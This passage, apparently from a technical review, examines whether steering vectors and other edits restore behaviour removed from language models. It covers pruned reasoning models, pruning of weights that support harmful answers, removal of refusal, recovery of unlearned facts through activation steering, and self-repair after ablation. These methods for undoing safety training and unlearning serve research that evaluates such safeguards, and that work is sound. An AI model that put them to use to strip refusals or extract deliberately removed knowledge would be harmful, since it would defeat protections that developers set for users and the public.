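Steering usually made the models finish more of their responses, and accuracy rose by a smaller amount. At 60% sparsity, averaged over the six models and three benchmarks, accuracy rose by 3.7 points and the share of finished responses by 11.2 points. In OpenThinker3 7B, accuracy on AIME-25 and code each rose by about 5 points at the same sparsity. The vectors came only from mathematics problems, so the gains on code suggest that the vectors encode something more general than solutions to particular problems.

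Many of the individual gains are within the noise. Nguyen and colleagues repeated some tests with 16 responses per problem, combining the results for unpruned and pruned versions. OpenThinker3 7B gained 2.1 points on AIME-25 and 1.1 on code, and Qwen 7B gained 1.5 on code. These three gains were only just statistically significant, and Qwen 7B's gain of 1.5 points on AIME-25 was not significant (p = 0.171).

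The most convincing evidence that steering addressed the failure to stop comes from following individual MATH-500 responses. An unfinished response might come out right on a second attempt by luck, so the researchers reran the unsteered models with a different random seed. At 60% sparsity, 17.1% of the unfinished responses became correct in the rerun, compared with 25.8% with steering in the 1.5B Qwen model, 36.1% in the 7B and 44.2% in the 14B. Steering did not make the models better at finding answers: among responses that had finished with a wrong answer, 31.2% became correct with steering and 31.9% in the rerun.

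The steering vector also affected the text before the end of the response. At 60% sparsity, the 7B model paused to reconsider 12.3 times per 1,000 tokens on MATH-500, compared with 7.1 times for the unpruned model. Steering reduced the pruned model's rate to 5.8. If the vector had only raised the score of the stop token, the text before that token would probably have changed less.

Reversing the vector had the opposite effect. On code, with the 7B model at 60% sparsity, α = −2 reduced the share of finished responses from 34.2% to 1.8%, and α = 2 raised it to 57.9%. The researchers did not steer with a random vector of the same length, which would have been a valuable control at these steering strengths. The closest substitute is their comparison with SEAL, an existing steering method that discourages reflection in general. SEAL's vectors had cosine similarities of about 0.15 to 0.31 with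 the new ones. Across all the tests, they raised the share of finished responses by 5.8 points, compared with 5.9 for the new vectors, but they lowered accuracy in 40 of 72 cases. Apparently, many different vectors can make a pruned model stop, and the choice of vector matters more for whether it stops with a good answer.

Steering also improved unpruned models, so part of its effect isn't repair. It raised their accuracy by 1.6 points on average, and it raised the unpruned 7B model's share of finished code responses from 83.7% to 89.2%. The vector may generally push models towards finishing their responses, which helps more as pruning makes unfinished responses more common.

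### Where steering stops working

At 70% sparsity, both Qwen 7B and Qwen 14B scored zero on the programming problems, with or without steering. The two 1.5B models had already reached zero at 60%. Other pruning methods did more damage at the same sparsity. With Wanda and ordinary web text, the 7B model solved 0.3% of the programming problems at 60% sparsity, and steering raised this to only 2.1%.

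On MATH-500, steering still helped when the model no longer recognised the stopping point. At 70% sparsity, the 7B model gave the stop token a probability of only 0.04 in the replayed text, yet steering raised accuracy from 21.9% to 39.7%, a larger gain than at any lower sparsity. The benefit seems to depend on whether the model still finds answers that it fails to deliver. The researchers calculated that accuracy would have been 43.7% if every unfinished response that stated the right answer had counted as correct, so steering had many answers to recover on MATH-500, but apparently none on code.

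At 60% sparsity, crediting the answers that the 7B model had found but not delivered would have raised its accuracy from 70.2% to 75.2%, while the unpruned model scored 85.1%. On this measure, the failure to deliver those answers explains only about a third of the lost accuracy. The estimate is rough, partly because some unfinished responses must have received credit already. OpenThinker3 1.5B was right on 17.6% of MATH-500 problems at 60% sparsity, although only 13.4% of its responses finished.

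The researchers also recovered answers without steering, by inserting the stop token after a fixed number of tokens and prompting for an answer. At 70% sparsity, the 7B model scored 43.3% on MATH-500 with this method, slightly better than with steering, and the 14B model scored 31.9%, compared with 22.1% with steering. The method was worse for less heavily pruned models because it interrupted useful reasoning. Its success with heavily pruned models shows that forcing a model past a single obstacle can improve its results even if this restores none of the original computation.

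Retraining recovered performance that no steering vector did. The researchers trained small adjustments to the surviving weights, leaving the zeros in place, on reasoning written by the unpruned 14B model. At 70% sparsity, the 14B model then reached 58.0% on MATH-500 and 17.9% on code. Some of the smaller models' gain may have been new learning from a stronger teacher, but the 14B model's teacher was its own unpruned version. This agrees with the algebra at the start of the section, since a trained change to the weights, unlike a fixed vector, can respond differently to each input.

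### Zeroing the weights behind harmful responses

The reasoning models lost a huge number of weights, which were not chosen to remove any particular behaviour. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) instead looked for the few weights that a model needs to comply with harmful requests, and set those to zero. Their main experiments used versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5 32B trained to follow instructions and refuse unsafe requests.

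The search starts from harmful requests paired with responses from a version of the same model whose refusals the researchers had disabled. For each pair they define a loss L = −log p(response | prompt), which is high when the model considers the response unlikely. Every weight W then gets the score

I = W × ∂L/∂W

Setting a weight W to zero changes it by −W, so to a first approximation it changes the loss by −I, where I is the weight's score. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 has a score of −0.1, so deleting it should raise the loss by about 0.1. The response becomes less likely, which means the weight had been making it more likely. The method leaves weights with positive scores alone, because they had been making the response less likely. Each score is an average over 412 pairs.

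A weight that supports harmful responses may also support everything else the model writes. To protect general abilities, Orgad and colleagues also scored the weights on 412 ordinary instructions and answers. This time they ignored the sign of the score, to keep any weight with a large influence in either direction. The highest-scoring weights formed the preservation set, and the researchers deleted only weights outside this set that ranked high for harmful responses. They chose the two cut-offs on separate data, to keep harmfulness low while losing as little of the model's trivia knowledge as possible.

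Pruning set about 0.0005 to 0.001% of all weights to zero, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. Harmful responses fell sharply in all three models under several kinds of attack. Most general abilities changed little, and instruction-following declined the most. The pruned models also refused harmless requests for financial advice more often, so some of the deleted weights had probably been limiting refusals.

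Two controls show that the choice of weights mattered. Deleting a random set of weights with matching magnitudes did not have the same effect, and neither did deleting the weights that came next in the ranking. The method does not work for every target, however. When the researchers used it to try to remove factual knowledge, they could not separate that knowledge from other abilities.

Deleting weights chosen for one kind of harm also reduced other kinds. For instance, deleting the weights that supported responses about malware reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, even though the researchers had excluded overlapping requests. The weights that supported harmful responses were much more clearly separated from ordinary abilities in safety-trained models than in earlier versions of those models.

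### Removing refusal as well

Some of the sharp fall in harmful responses came from the model refusing more. When the researchers wrote the start of a compliant response for the pruned model, it tended to go back to refusing. They therefore pruned a second set of weights to remove refusal too, and tested the models again.

If the first pruning had only strengthened refusal, removing refusal with the second should have restored the harmful responses. Instead, the models often answered harmful requests with incoherent text. The second pruning alone can't explain this, because models given only that pruning still complied. The two prunings might do more damage together than separately, but the simplest reading is that the first had broken something needed to produce the responses, and that refusal had hidden this damage, which removing refusal couldn't repair.

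The models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones and explain what was wrong with the harmful ones. At first they tended to refuse questions that tested this, and they showed these abilities only when the researchers started the answers for them. Conversely, removing refusal left them able to produce harmful text. The different abilities relied on largely separate weights.

Further training on examples of harmful responses restored most of the lost behaviour, though some retrained models imitated the form of a harmful answer without usable content. Orgad and colleagues take the recovery as evidence that pruning disrupted the model's ability to produce such responses but left much of the underlying knowledge intact. They note that the deleted weights are necessary for the behaviour but are not the whole mechanism, since a model that keeps only those weights does not work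 at all.

### Would a vector have worked?

The main experiments on harmful responses changed prompts and weights, not activations. The study used pruning even to remove refusal, which other researchers usually do by deleting a direction from the activations. It therefore doesn't establish whether a steering vector could restore the removed behaviour, and its results give some support to each answer.

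The pruning deleted few weights, and the same ones are involved in different kinds of harm. They may therefore resemble the general recall signal in the earlier example of capital cities, which a single added direction could replace. If the pruning mostly removed a common signal to go ahead with a response, a fixed vector might replace that signal, and the surviving knowledge would supply the content. The quick recovery after training is compatible with this explanation.

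That account explains the incoherent text less well. In the toy network, a model without the signal does not perform the behaviour, but nothing makes it write nonsense. The incoherence suggests that the deletions disturbed computations that vary from word to word, which a constant vector cannot replace. The researchers also found that harmful generation depends on weights spread across the layers, whereas refusal depends on a short run of neighbouring layers. A vector added at one layer is less likely to repair damage in many places, some of them in later layers. One could settle the matter safely by pruning a harmless behaviour with the same score and then trying to steer it back.

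The reasoning models fit the writer and reader argument more clearly, but only for one part of what they lost. At moderate sparsity, they still found some answers and recognised finished solutions, and steering them towards finishing let them use both abilities. Where pruning had destroyed the ability to solve a problem, the same steering at most made them give a wrong answer sooner.

### Pasting activations from another model

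If a fixed vector is too simple to replace a lost computation, an experimenter can instead use activations from a model that still performs it. A 2026 forum post describes trying this with models that had learned to give bad medical advice. The bad behaviour came from a small trained addition to the weights of Qwen2.5 7B. The original weights remained in place, and none had been set to zero.

The author ran the original and the altered model on the same prompts and copied the outputs of selected attention heads from the first into the second. A search selected 17 heads in layers 12 to 19. A language model then judged answers to 36 new medical questions without knowing which system had written them. It judged 3 of the altered model's answers safe. Copying in the outputs of the 17 heads raised this to 27, close to the original model's 30, while removing a single direction from the altered model's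 activations raised it to 10. In Llama 3.1 8B, where the search selected a different set of components, copying raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original model.

Pasting activations from the original model can supply the part of Et that varies, which a fixed vector cannot, because the copied activations differ for every prompt and token. However, the original model has to run alongside the altered one. As with the features inserted into image classifiers, the result is also weaker evidence about what the altered model can still compute on its own.

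These are small experiments, and the author describes the numbers as worked examples, not measurements. Each model had one training run, and a language model judged the answers. On a multiple-choice test, the 17 heads increased the model's preference for safe answers far more than 17 random components did. However, they also raised its confidence on unrelated science questions, so some of the improvement may not have been specific to medical advice.

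## Steering models that were trained to forget

Unlearning usually changes all the weights of a matrix W slightly, giving W + ΔW, so the component adds an extra ΔWt to the residual stream for an input t. As with pruning, a fixed vector can cancel only the part of this change that is the same for every input, and the size of that part depends on the training objective. A single vector may undo most of the unlearning if the model can meet the objective by learning one response to every forbidden question, but if training has corrupted each fact separately, a single vector cannot repair them all.

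### What the objectives ask of the weights

Let x be a question from the forget set, y its true answer, and p(y|x) the probability that the model gives to that answer. Gradient ascent, in this notation, minimises

log p(y|x)

This objective only lowers the probability of the true answer, so the model may refuse, invent another answer or write nonsense. The objective has no minimum, because the logarithm of the probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training can therefore keep changing the weights long after the model has stopped giving the answer.

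Negative preference optimisation (NPO) pushes less hard as it succeeds. It compares the model with a frozen reference model and minimises

(2/β) log(1 + r^β), where r = p(y|x) / p_ref(y|x)

Differentiating this gives the gradient-ascent step multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). If β = 0.1, the multiplier is 1 when the answer has the same probability under both models, 0.77 when its probability under the trained model is a hundredth of that under the reference model, and 0.18 when it is a ten-billionth.

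Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also gives the model something to say instead. The trainers pair the true answer y with a refusal y⁺, such as "I'm not sure", and minimise

−log σ(β log[p(y⁺|x)/p_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[p(y|x)/p_ref(y|x)])

where σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the refusal gains on the true answer. A model could satisfy this objective by recognising the topic and refusing, with no change to the knowledge itself.

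Representation misdirection (RMU) trains the activations at one chosen layer. It minimises

‖h(x) − cu‖² + λ‖h(z) − h₀(z)‖²

where u is a random direction, c sets its length, z is ordinary text and h₀ is the activation before unlearning. Later layers then receive much the same meaningless signal whenever the forbidden topic comes up. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, therefore class gradient ascent and DPO as acting mainly on outputs, and RMU as distorting the internal representations.

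Misdirection trains something like a steering vector into the weights, along with when to apply it. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) compares variants of misdirection that use a chosen concept's vector with steering an unmodified model by the same vector at run time. The trained versions removed the target knowledge selectively. Run-time steering changed the behaviour linked to the concept, but it either left both target and general knowledge unchanged or degraded both.

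A different approach trains the model on false replacements for the facts. Eldan and Russinovich made a well-known model this way in 2023 by fine-tuning Llama 2 on altered material about Harry Potter. This training is meant to replace the old associations in the weights with new ones, so cancelling the change would not necessarily bring the old ones back.

### Invented authors in five languages

The most detailed steering experiment on unlearned models is in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, which Chaoyi Xiang and colleagues at the University of Melbourne presented at ICML in 2026. They started from TOFU, a data set with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. They translated it from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B on it, and made the models unlearn the 1% that covers two of the authors. Because the authors are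 invented, the models almost certainly knew nothing about them before the fine-tuning.

The researchers mainly used DPO, with refusals drawn at random from a pool of 100. They added a penalty that kept the model's answers about the other authors close to the originals. A separate language model scored each answer by judging whether the answer and the true answer implied each other. Human annotators agreed with these judgements in 89% of the cases they checked. A Qwen model fine-tuned in English scored 93 out of 100 on the questions to be forgotten. Unlearning in English lowered that score by 90 points and the score on the retained authors by 7.

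Unlearning in one language often affected others. A model fine-tuned in Turkish scored 99 in Turkish and 11 on the same questions in English, yet unlearning in English lowered its Turkish score by 55 points. The models could also retrieve facts that they could not express in the language of the question. One fine-tuned in English scored 61 points higher on German questions when the prompt told it to answer in English. The researchers conclude that the models map questions in different languages to a shared representation, and that unlearning acts mostly in the later layers, which turn this representation into words.

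The Turkish result fits only part of that account. If the change had affected only how the model produces English words, the model should still have been able to answer in Turkish. A suppressing signal shared by all the languages would explain the result better.

### Which layers changed

To see where unlearning had changed the model, the researchers recorded the activation at the last token of each question before and after unlearning. The cosine similarity between the two activations stayed very high through about the first two thirds of the layers, then fell sharply. This is the main evidence that the early and middle layers still process the questions as before.

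The evidence from cosine similarity is weaker than it looks, because similarities in these models are high even between unrelated questions. The researchers also used principal component analysis, which projects the activations onto the directions in which they vary most. On Chinese questions, it clearly separated the unlearned model from the fine-tuned one by layer 10, but on English questions the two often stayed in the same broad cluster. The unlearned model also differed from the base model, which had never seen the authors, from the earliest layers onwards. The researchers take this to mean that unlearning had suppressed or reorganised the knowledge without fully removing it. But damage to the model could also make its activations differ from the base model's, so this difference does not by itself show that the facts survived.

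More useful for steering is the way they divide up the change. For question i, the difference between the unlearned and the fine-tuned activation is

Δᵢ = g + εᵢ

where g is common to all the questions and εᵢ is specific to one. In most languages the common part stayed about the same size from layer to layer, while the specific part grew towards the output. A fixed vector can cancel g but not εᵢ.

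### A vector from other authors

To keep the forgotten answers out of the vector, the researchers chose other authors from the retained set and trained a second copy of the fine-tuned model to forget them instead. They ran the fine-tuned model and this copy on English questions about the newly forgotten authors, averaged the differences in activations at each layer, and rescaled the result to length 1.

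The researchers then ran the first unlearned model on the original forgotten questions and subtracted the vector at the current token:

h′ = h − α‖h‖g

In Qwen, the researchers steered at three consecutive layers, each with its own vector. Steering in the middle and later layers recovered more than half of the lost score in English. The vectors came only from English questions, but they also brought back facts in the other four languages, especially Chinese. The researchers summarise the recovery as 50% for Qwen and 90% for Gemma.

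Both figures are upper bounds. The researchers chose the strength α and the number of layers using the forgotten questions themselves, to estimate the most an attacker with ideal settings could extract. Settings chosen on other questions would probably recover less. But the tuning cannot have supplied the 40 answers, because choosing among settings adds very little information.

*What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (Jumle, 2026) also provides evidence that a fixed vector stores facts poorly. Jumle tried to use steering vectors to give two Qwen3.5 models new information. The models used the stored facts cleanly at most 15% of the time, compared with 96 to 98% when the same facts were in the prompt. Jumle argues that a fixed shift can keep only content that does not depend on the question. The answers in the Melbourne experiment must therefore have come from the model,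 so the result is a good example of restoration.

Random vectors of the same size also produced small gains in Qwen, but these were much weaker and less consistent than the real vector's. The researchers suggest that a large random push partly dilutes the suppressing signal. They ran the random vectors at the strength chosen for the real vector, so tuning them separately might have helped slightly.

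The pushes were large. In Qwen, α was 0.5 for English and Chinese and 0.8 for the other languages. Three pushes at 0.5 add up to about 1.8 times the activation's original length if the three vectors point the same way, at right angles to the activation, and the layers between them add little. In Gemma, α ranged from 0.8 to 1.2 and the researchers steered more layers. Unlearning had changed the middle layers much less than steering did, so the steered activations were probably not copies of the original ones. The researchers later found that they could instead steer every layer with a much smaller α, which makes the size of the push less of a concern.

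This method is also more useful as a test than as an attack, because building the vector requires the fine-tuned model, and anyone who has that model can ask it for the facts.

### Recovery under other objectives

The researchers repeated the experiment with gradient ascent and NPO in Gemma, and with a vector built from Chinese questions in Qwen. The table gives the best recovery scores (%) they report for each query language.

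| Model and objective | English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, DPO, vector from Chinese questions | 68.2 | 49.9 | 41.7 | 38.2 | 56.2 |
| Gemma, gradient ascent | 55.8 | 80.6 | 41.6 | 62.5 | 52.1 |
| Gemma, NPO | 69.0 | 63.3 | 57.5 | 66.0 | 51.5 |

In Gemma, gradient ascent and NPO average about 60%, compared with about 90% for DPO. If the scores are comparable, the training objectives would predict this gap. DPO teaches the model to refuse every question in much the same way, so the common part g should account for most of the change. Gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of each answer without specifying a shared alternative, which may leave more damage in εᵢ. But the difference between Qwen and Gemma under DPO is just as large, so the objective is not the only factor.

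*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes a similar division in ordinary forgetting, where a model loses old facts while learning new ones. The model loses access to all the old facts together through a shared shift in its activations, while the individual facts erode more slowly. The shared shift can reverse as training continues. The evidence comes from a deliberately extreme minimal model and one pretrained model, neither of which was trained to forget. If unlearning works in a similar way, a steering vector could restore access but not repair the eroded facts, so recovery would normally be partial.

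The Melbourne researchers caution that their models had learned the facts through recent fine-tuning, that the forget set was very small, and that the questions needed no complex reasoning. Knowledge from the original training may respond differently to unlearning. Harry Potter is a useful comparison because Llama 2 learned about him from many sources during its original training.

### Steering with anonymised questions

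Two years earlier, Seyitoğlu, Kuvshinov and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Unlearned Information from LLMs with Activation Steering*, had tried to recover what Eldan and Russinovich's model had forgotten. They wrote 62 short questions that ordinary Llama 2 could answer easily, such as who Harry Potter's best male friend is. For each one they produced anonymised versions, in which unrelated names replaced everything specific to the books. Their steering vector for a question Q is

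S = A(Q) − mean A(Q*)

where A is the activation and Q* stands for the anonymised versions. They added 2S just before the final layer, and only while the model was choosing the first token of its answer.

This vector comes from the unlearned model itself and is different for every question. If m is the mean activation on the anonymised questions, the original activation is m + S and the steered one is m + 3S. The edit therefore triples the remaining difference between the activation for a question about Harry Potter and the mean activation for its anonymised versions. In the terms used earlier for deleted directions, this is closer to amplification than to adding a fixed vector, so it can succeed only if some of the signal is left.

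Seyitoğlu and colleagues sampled 2,000 answers to each question, using a setting that made the answers vary widely. They counted an answer as correct if it contained a keyword that revealed the forgotten information. They measured confidence by how often the answer's most common word appeared across the samples, and tested how well this separated correct answers from wrong ones. The area under the ROC curve was 0.98 for ordinary Llama 2, 0.75 for the unlearned model and 0.92 for the unlearned model with steering. The 0.75 shows that the unlearned model was already leaking the knowledge before steering.

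The method failed on narrower facts. The researchers tested a model based on Phi-1.5 with 40 questions about two of the invented TOFU authors. For almost every question, steering lowered the frequency of correct answers or left it unchanged. They also steered GPT-2-XL after using ROME, which edits the weights to replace a single fact with a false one. Steering made the false answer less likely but did not bring back the true one. When the true answer did rank fairly high, the question contained a clue to it, such as a Korean name suggesting that the person speaks Korean.

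Seyitoğlu and colleagues think the difference comes from how broad the removed knowledge was. A model has many routes from Harry Potter to his best friend, through their school, their adventures and the texts about them, and steering can reconnect some of these. But it may have learned an invented author's birthplace from a single sentence. This explanation is plausible, but the three tests also used different models and different removal methods.

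The Melbourne vector recovered equally narrow facts from the same data set, which suggests that breadth is not the full explanation. The difference between the vectors may matter more. In the earlier example of capital cities, a neuron needs both the direction for a country and a general recall signal. Anonymised steering strengthens the direction for the subject, which helps little if the general signal is missing. The Melbourne vector reverses a change common to all the forgotten authors, so it may act more like a replacement for the general signal. Another possible explanation is that the Phi model lost more knowledge.

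### One Harry Potter model, two verdicts

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) tested three unlearned models in *Watch the Weights* and describe the Harry Potter model as the most resistant to steering. A model that had lost hazardous technical knowledge through representation misdirection regained a substantial part of it when steered.

Both studies used the Harry Potter model that Eldan and Russinovich published, so a difference between models does not explain the disagreement. But they used different steering methods. Zhong and Raghunathan compared the model's weights with those of the original Llama 2 chat model, identified the directions along which fine-tuning had most changed the layers' outputs, and removed the activation's component along those directions when it was unusually large. This can remove a suppressing signal that the fine-tuning added, but unlike anonymised steering, it does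 not amplify what remains of the original knowledge.

They also judged success differently. Seyitoğlu and colleagues gave the model the start of an answer, looked for keywords in the next ten tokens, and calculated a score from thousands of samples. Zhong and Raghunathan let the model write a reply by always choosing the most probable token. They report no overall score for recovery in this model and base their verdict on one printed example. When asked what sort of creature Aragog is, the unsteered model placed him in a story called "Harry Huggins". The steered model correctly placed him in the Harry Potter series and described a giant spider, but it named R.L. Stine as the author and invented a home planet.

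Zhong and Raghunathan count this as a failure because the model's replies still reflected false beliefs. It might have counted as a success under the 2024 scoring rule, since "spider" is the kind of keyword that indicates a leak. The two studies may therefore have produced much the same result, a model that retained some of the knowledge but mixed it with false substitutes. Testing this would require applying both kinds of steering to the same 62 questions and scoring the replies both ways.

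Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that fine-tuning on false facts makes deeper changes than misdirection does, which is consistent with the two training objectives. Misdirection sends many inputs towards one random direction, so they share much of the damage. Replacing facts teaches the model something different for each question, and a false answer can remain even when steering has weakened whatever suppressed the true one. The ROME result is also consistent with this, since steering weakened the substitute fact without recovering the original.

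### What looks like suppression

On this evidence, DPO with refusals looks most like suppression, at least for small sets of recently learned facts. Representation misdirection also appears to leave much of the knowledge in place. Gradient ascent and NPO probably combine suppression with some damage to individual facts. Replacing facts with false ones has resisted steering best, but the evidence is one printed reply and a handful of edited facts in an old model. The knowledge may also remain in the model even when steering fails to recover it.

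Peleg and colleagues give a further reason not to rank the unlearning methods by a single test. They used gradient ascent, DPO, RMU and two versions of NPO to remove knowledge of Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare from three chat models, then tried to recover it in four ways, including anonymised steering. For each unlearned model, they also measured how much the difference vectors between real and anonymised questions varied in direction. Putting worked examples in the prompt tended to recover less knowledge from models whose vectors varied more, with a rank correlation of −0.51. Other geometric measures predicted the success of steering better, and the direction of the relationship depended on the kind of attack. Knowledge that steering fails to recover may therefore still be recoverable by another attack.

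### A model that never learned the facts

The scatter measure assumes that a model's difference vectors point the same way when it has learned a subject and scatter when it has not. Because retraining a model without the subject is too expensive, Peleg and colleagues instead compared Harry Potter with invented TOFU authors who were not in the models' training data. The measure separated the two in all ten models they tested, but the two sets of questions also differed in how many subjects they covered. The 100 TOFU questions must cover at least five unrelated authors, since there are only 20 for each, while the Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world. The TOFU vectors might therefore scatter more even in a model that could answer every question.

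A better control for the Melbourne experiment would take fairly little work. The researchers could fine-tune the base model on only the other 198 authors, steer it in the same way, and ask it about the missing two. Any correct answers would have to come from guesses, hints in the questions or a general improvement in the model's replies. The share of correct answers would show how much to subtract from the 50% or 90%, and it may not be zero. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen and Gemma scored 0.44 and 0.37 on a measure of how much of the true answers' wording appeared in their own, although they apparently had no information about the authors.

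Relearning methods can produce high accuracy even in a model that never had the knowledge. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) tests whether classifiers that have forgotten a class can learn it again. An existing relearning method raised accuracy on the missing class, averaged over ten classes, to 59% in models unlearned by fine-tuning and to 70% in models retrained from scratch without the class. The 59% is therefore not in itself evidence of hidden knowledge. A fixed steering vector can teach a model much less new information than retraining can, so it should produce a smaller gain in a model that never had the knowledge, but that gain still needs to be measured.

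One such control model may not be enough, because two models trained on the same data can differ internally. *Erased, but Not Gone* compares every pair among ten independently retrained models to measure the normal range of variation. Several unlearned models fell outside that range. A steering experiment could use the same design, and count recovery as evidence of surviving knowledge only if it exceeded what the same procedure achieved in every control model.

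Nobody has a version of Llama 2 trained without text about Harry Potter to use as a control. Invented facts make such a control practical, but they are also the least like the facts a model learns from thousands of different texts.

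## How removed behaviour returns without steering

An edited model may recover a removed behaviour before anyone adds a steering vector. Suppose an edit cuts a model's refusal rate from 90% to 6%, further training raises it to 61%, and a steering vector then raises it to 70%. An experimenter who compared the steered model with the freshly edited one would credit the vector with 64 percentage points, although it contributed only 9. Some recovery happens while the edited model is running, without further training.

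### Repair within a single run

When researchers ablate a component, the output often changes less than the component's own contribution would suggest. Later components receive a different residual stream and respond in ways that partly compensate for the missing contribution, an effect called self-repair.

Measuring this recovery requires two quantities. A component's direct effect is how much its output adds to a token's score, or logit, through the final matrix. Its total effect is how much the logit changes when the component is ablated and every later component runs again. If a component with a direct effect of 0.5 is ablated and the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the network has supplied the other 0.3.

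In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with 7 billion parameters as it completed 1,209 factual statements. They ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with the output it gave on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the original answer. Late MLPs, which normally lowered the score of the most likely token, lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Earlier researchers had suspected that such compensation came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, but this model had been trained without it.

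Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect when they ablated single attention heads on ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes exceeding the original loss. Part of it came from the final normalisation, which scales up what is left when an ablation shortens the residual stream. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, the logit changes by

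(S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

For example, if the logit is 15, the head's direct effect was 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the two terms are 0.30 and −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even if no later component changes its output. Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, although they treat this figure as a rough guide.

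They traced another part of the repair to neurons that partly erase what earlier components wrote. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, leaving a net gain of 0.3x. Ablating the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. A few neurons often accounted for much of this effect, but they differed between prompts.

The same arithmetic applies in reverse when an experimenter steers the ablated model. If the added vector supplies x again, the neuron subtracts 0.7x again, and the logit rises by only 0.3x. A vector can therefore fully replace the missing signal and still appear to have a weak effect.

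### Counterweights

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation. In October 2026, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argued in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of it does. On their account, the later components already oppose the signal in the intact model, rather than switching on when something is missing. An ablation removes the signal they were opposing.

A single ablation cannot distinguish these explanations, since it compares only two states of the model. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength of the signal. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and paired each statement with a version that had the opposite answer. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53 to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. If such a neuron has activation a on a statement and a′ on its partner, the researchers set it to

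a(λ) = (a + a′)/2 + λ(a − a′)/2

The dose λ is 1 when the neuron has its normal value and −1 when it has its partner's value. At 0 it is halfway between them and gives no information about which statement the model is reading. At each dose, the researchers measured how much later units, such as single neurons, contributed to the correct verdict. Between −1 and 1, the contribution E of most units followed a straight line:

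E(λ) = own + γλ

A unit with a negative slope γ is a counterweight. Suppose own is 0.5 and γ is −1.5. The unit contributes −1 in the intact model and 0.5 when λ is 0. Both values lie on the same line, own + γλ, so the increase does not show that the unit has a separate response to the ablation.

Of the 81 units that the neurons could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. Slopes tended to be steeper for units whose input weights aligned more closely with what the original neuron writes. This is good evidence that the connection exists before any ablation. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases the researchers checked, much less than in the 2024 study, though the two studies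 measured different things.

The dose scale also shows that, as with refusal directions, setting an activation to zero need not remove the signal. If a neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, zero corresponds to a dose of −3 on the true statement and +3 on the false one. Zeroing the neuron therefore reverses the signal on the true statement and strengthens it on the false one.

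The evidence for counterweights comes mainly from one task, in which the model gives a one-word verdict. The researchers also selected units whose weights favoured or suppressed words related to truth, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere. They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on a task where the model must work out which of two people a sentence refers to. Seven of the ten attention heads they could test followed the line, and all seven were counterweights.

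A study of a similar task suggests that released opposition is only part of the story. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, gave models sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and ablated the heads that retrieve "Mary". They measured the fall in the gap between the logits of the two names and divided the repair into three parts:

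fall in the gap = D − R − B − N

D is the direct contribution lost by ablating the heads. R is how much less the known suppressing heads oppose the answer, B is the net change in all the other heads and MLPs, and N is the effect of the final normalisation. With ten heads ablated in GPT-2 XL, the repair was 0.97 logits, with R contributing 0.32 and B 0.51. With twenty or more heads ablated, B was at least twice as large as R.

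This does not refute the counterweight account. A head that already supports the answer, and supports it more as the signal weakens, also has a negative slope in Ahmad and colleagues' terms. Gupta and colleagues did not measure slopes, so we cannot tell from their results whether the heads behind B follow such a line. Their results do show that reduced suppression alone leaves much of the repair unexplained.

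Backup components are also hard to identify in advance. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 Small by how much ablating each one alone changed the output. Eight known backup heads came near the bottom of this ranking but near the top once the main heads had been removed. An editor who ablates components one at a time to find those behind a behaviour could easily leave the backups in place.

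Self-repair may be weaker in larger models. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models at a loss of 0.5 logits. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, recovered slightly more than the full loss. In the largest, with 12 billion, about 0.38 logits of the loss still reached the output. This result may not extend beyond the name task, but it is a reason not to assume that a large model will resist an edit as well as a small one does.

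Self-repair begins the first time an edited model runs, so its effect is already present without steering. Comparing the edited model's output with and without the vector therefore avoids crediting the vector with the repair, which can happen when the steered output is compared with a prediction of what the ablation should have done.

### Fine-tuning after a directional edit

Training after the edit can restore far more of a behaviour, even when nobody intends it to. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, accepted at the language-processing conference EMNLP, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, then gave them ordinary further training. One edit reduced refusal by orthogonalising the weights against a refusal direction. The other shortened answers by amplifying a brevity direction.

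The researchers trained separate copies of each edited model in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learned to imitate 262,144 sample answers from OpenOrca, a general collection. The researchers estimate that about 0.1% of the collection's answers are refusals, which would be roughly 260 in their sample. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model wrote its own answers and a second model scored them, giving low scores to harmful ones. Both kinds of training therefore pushed the edited models somewhat towards refusing again.

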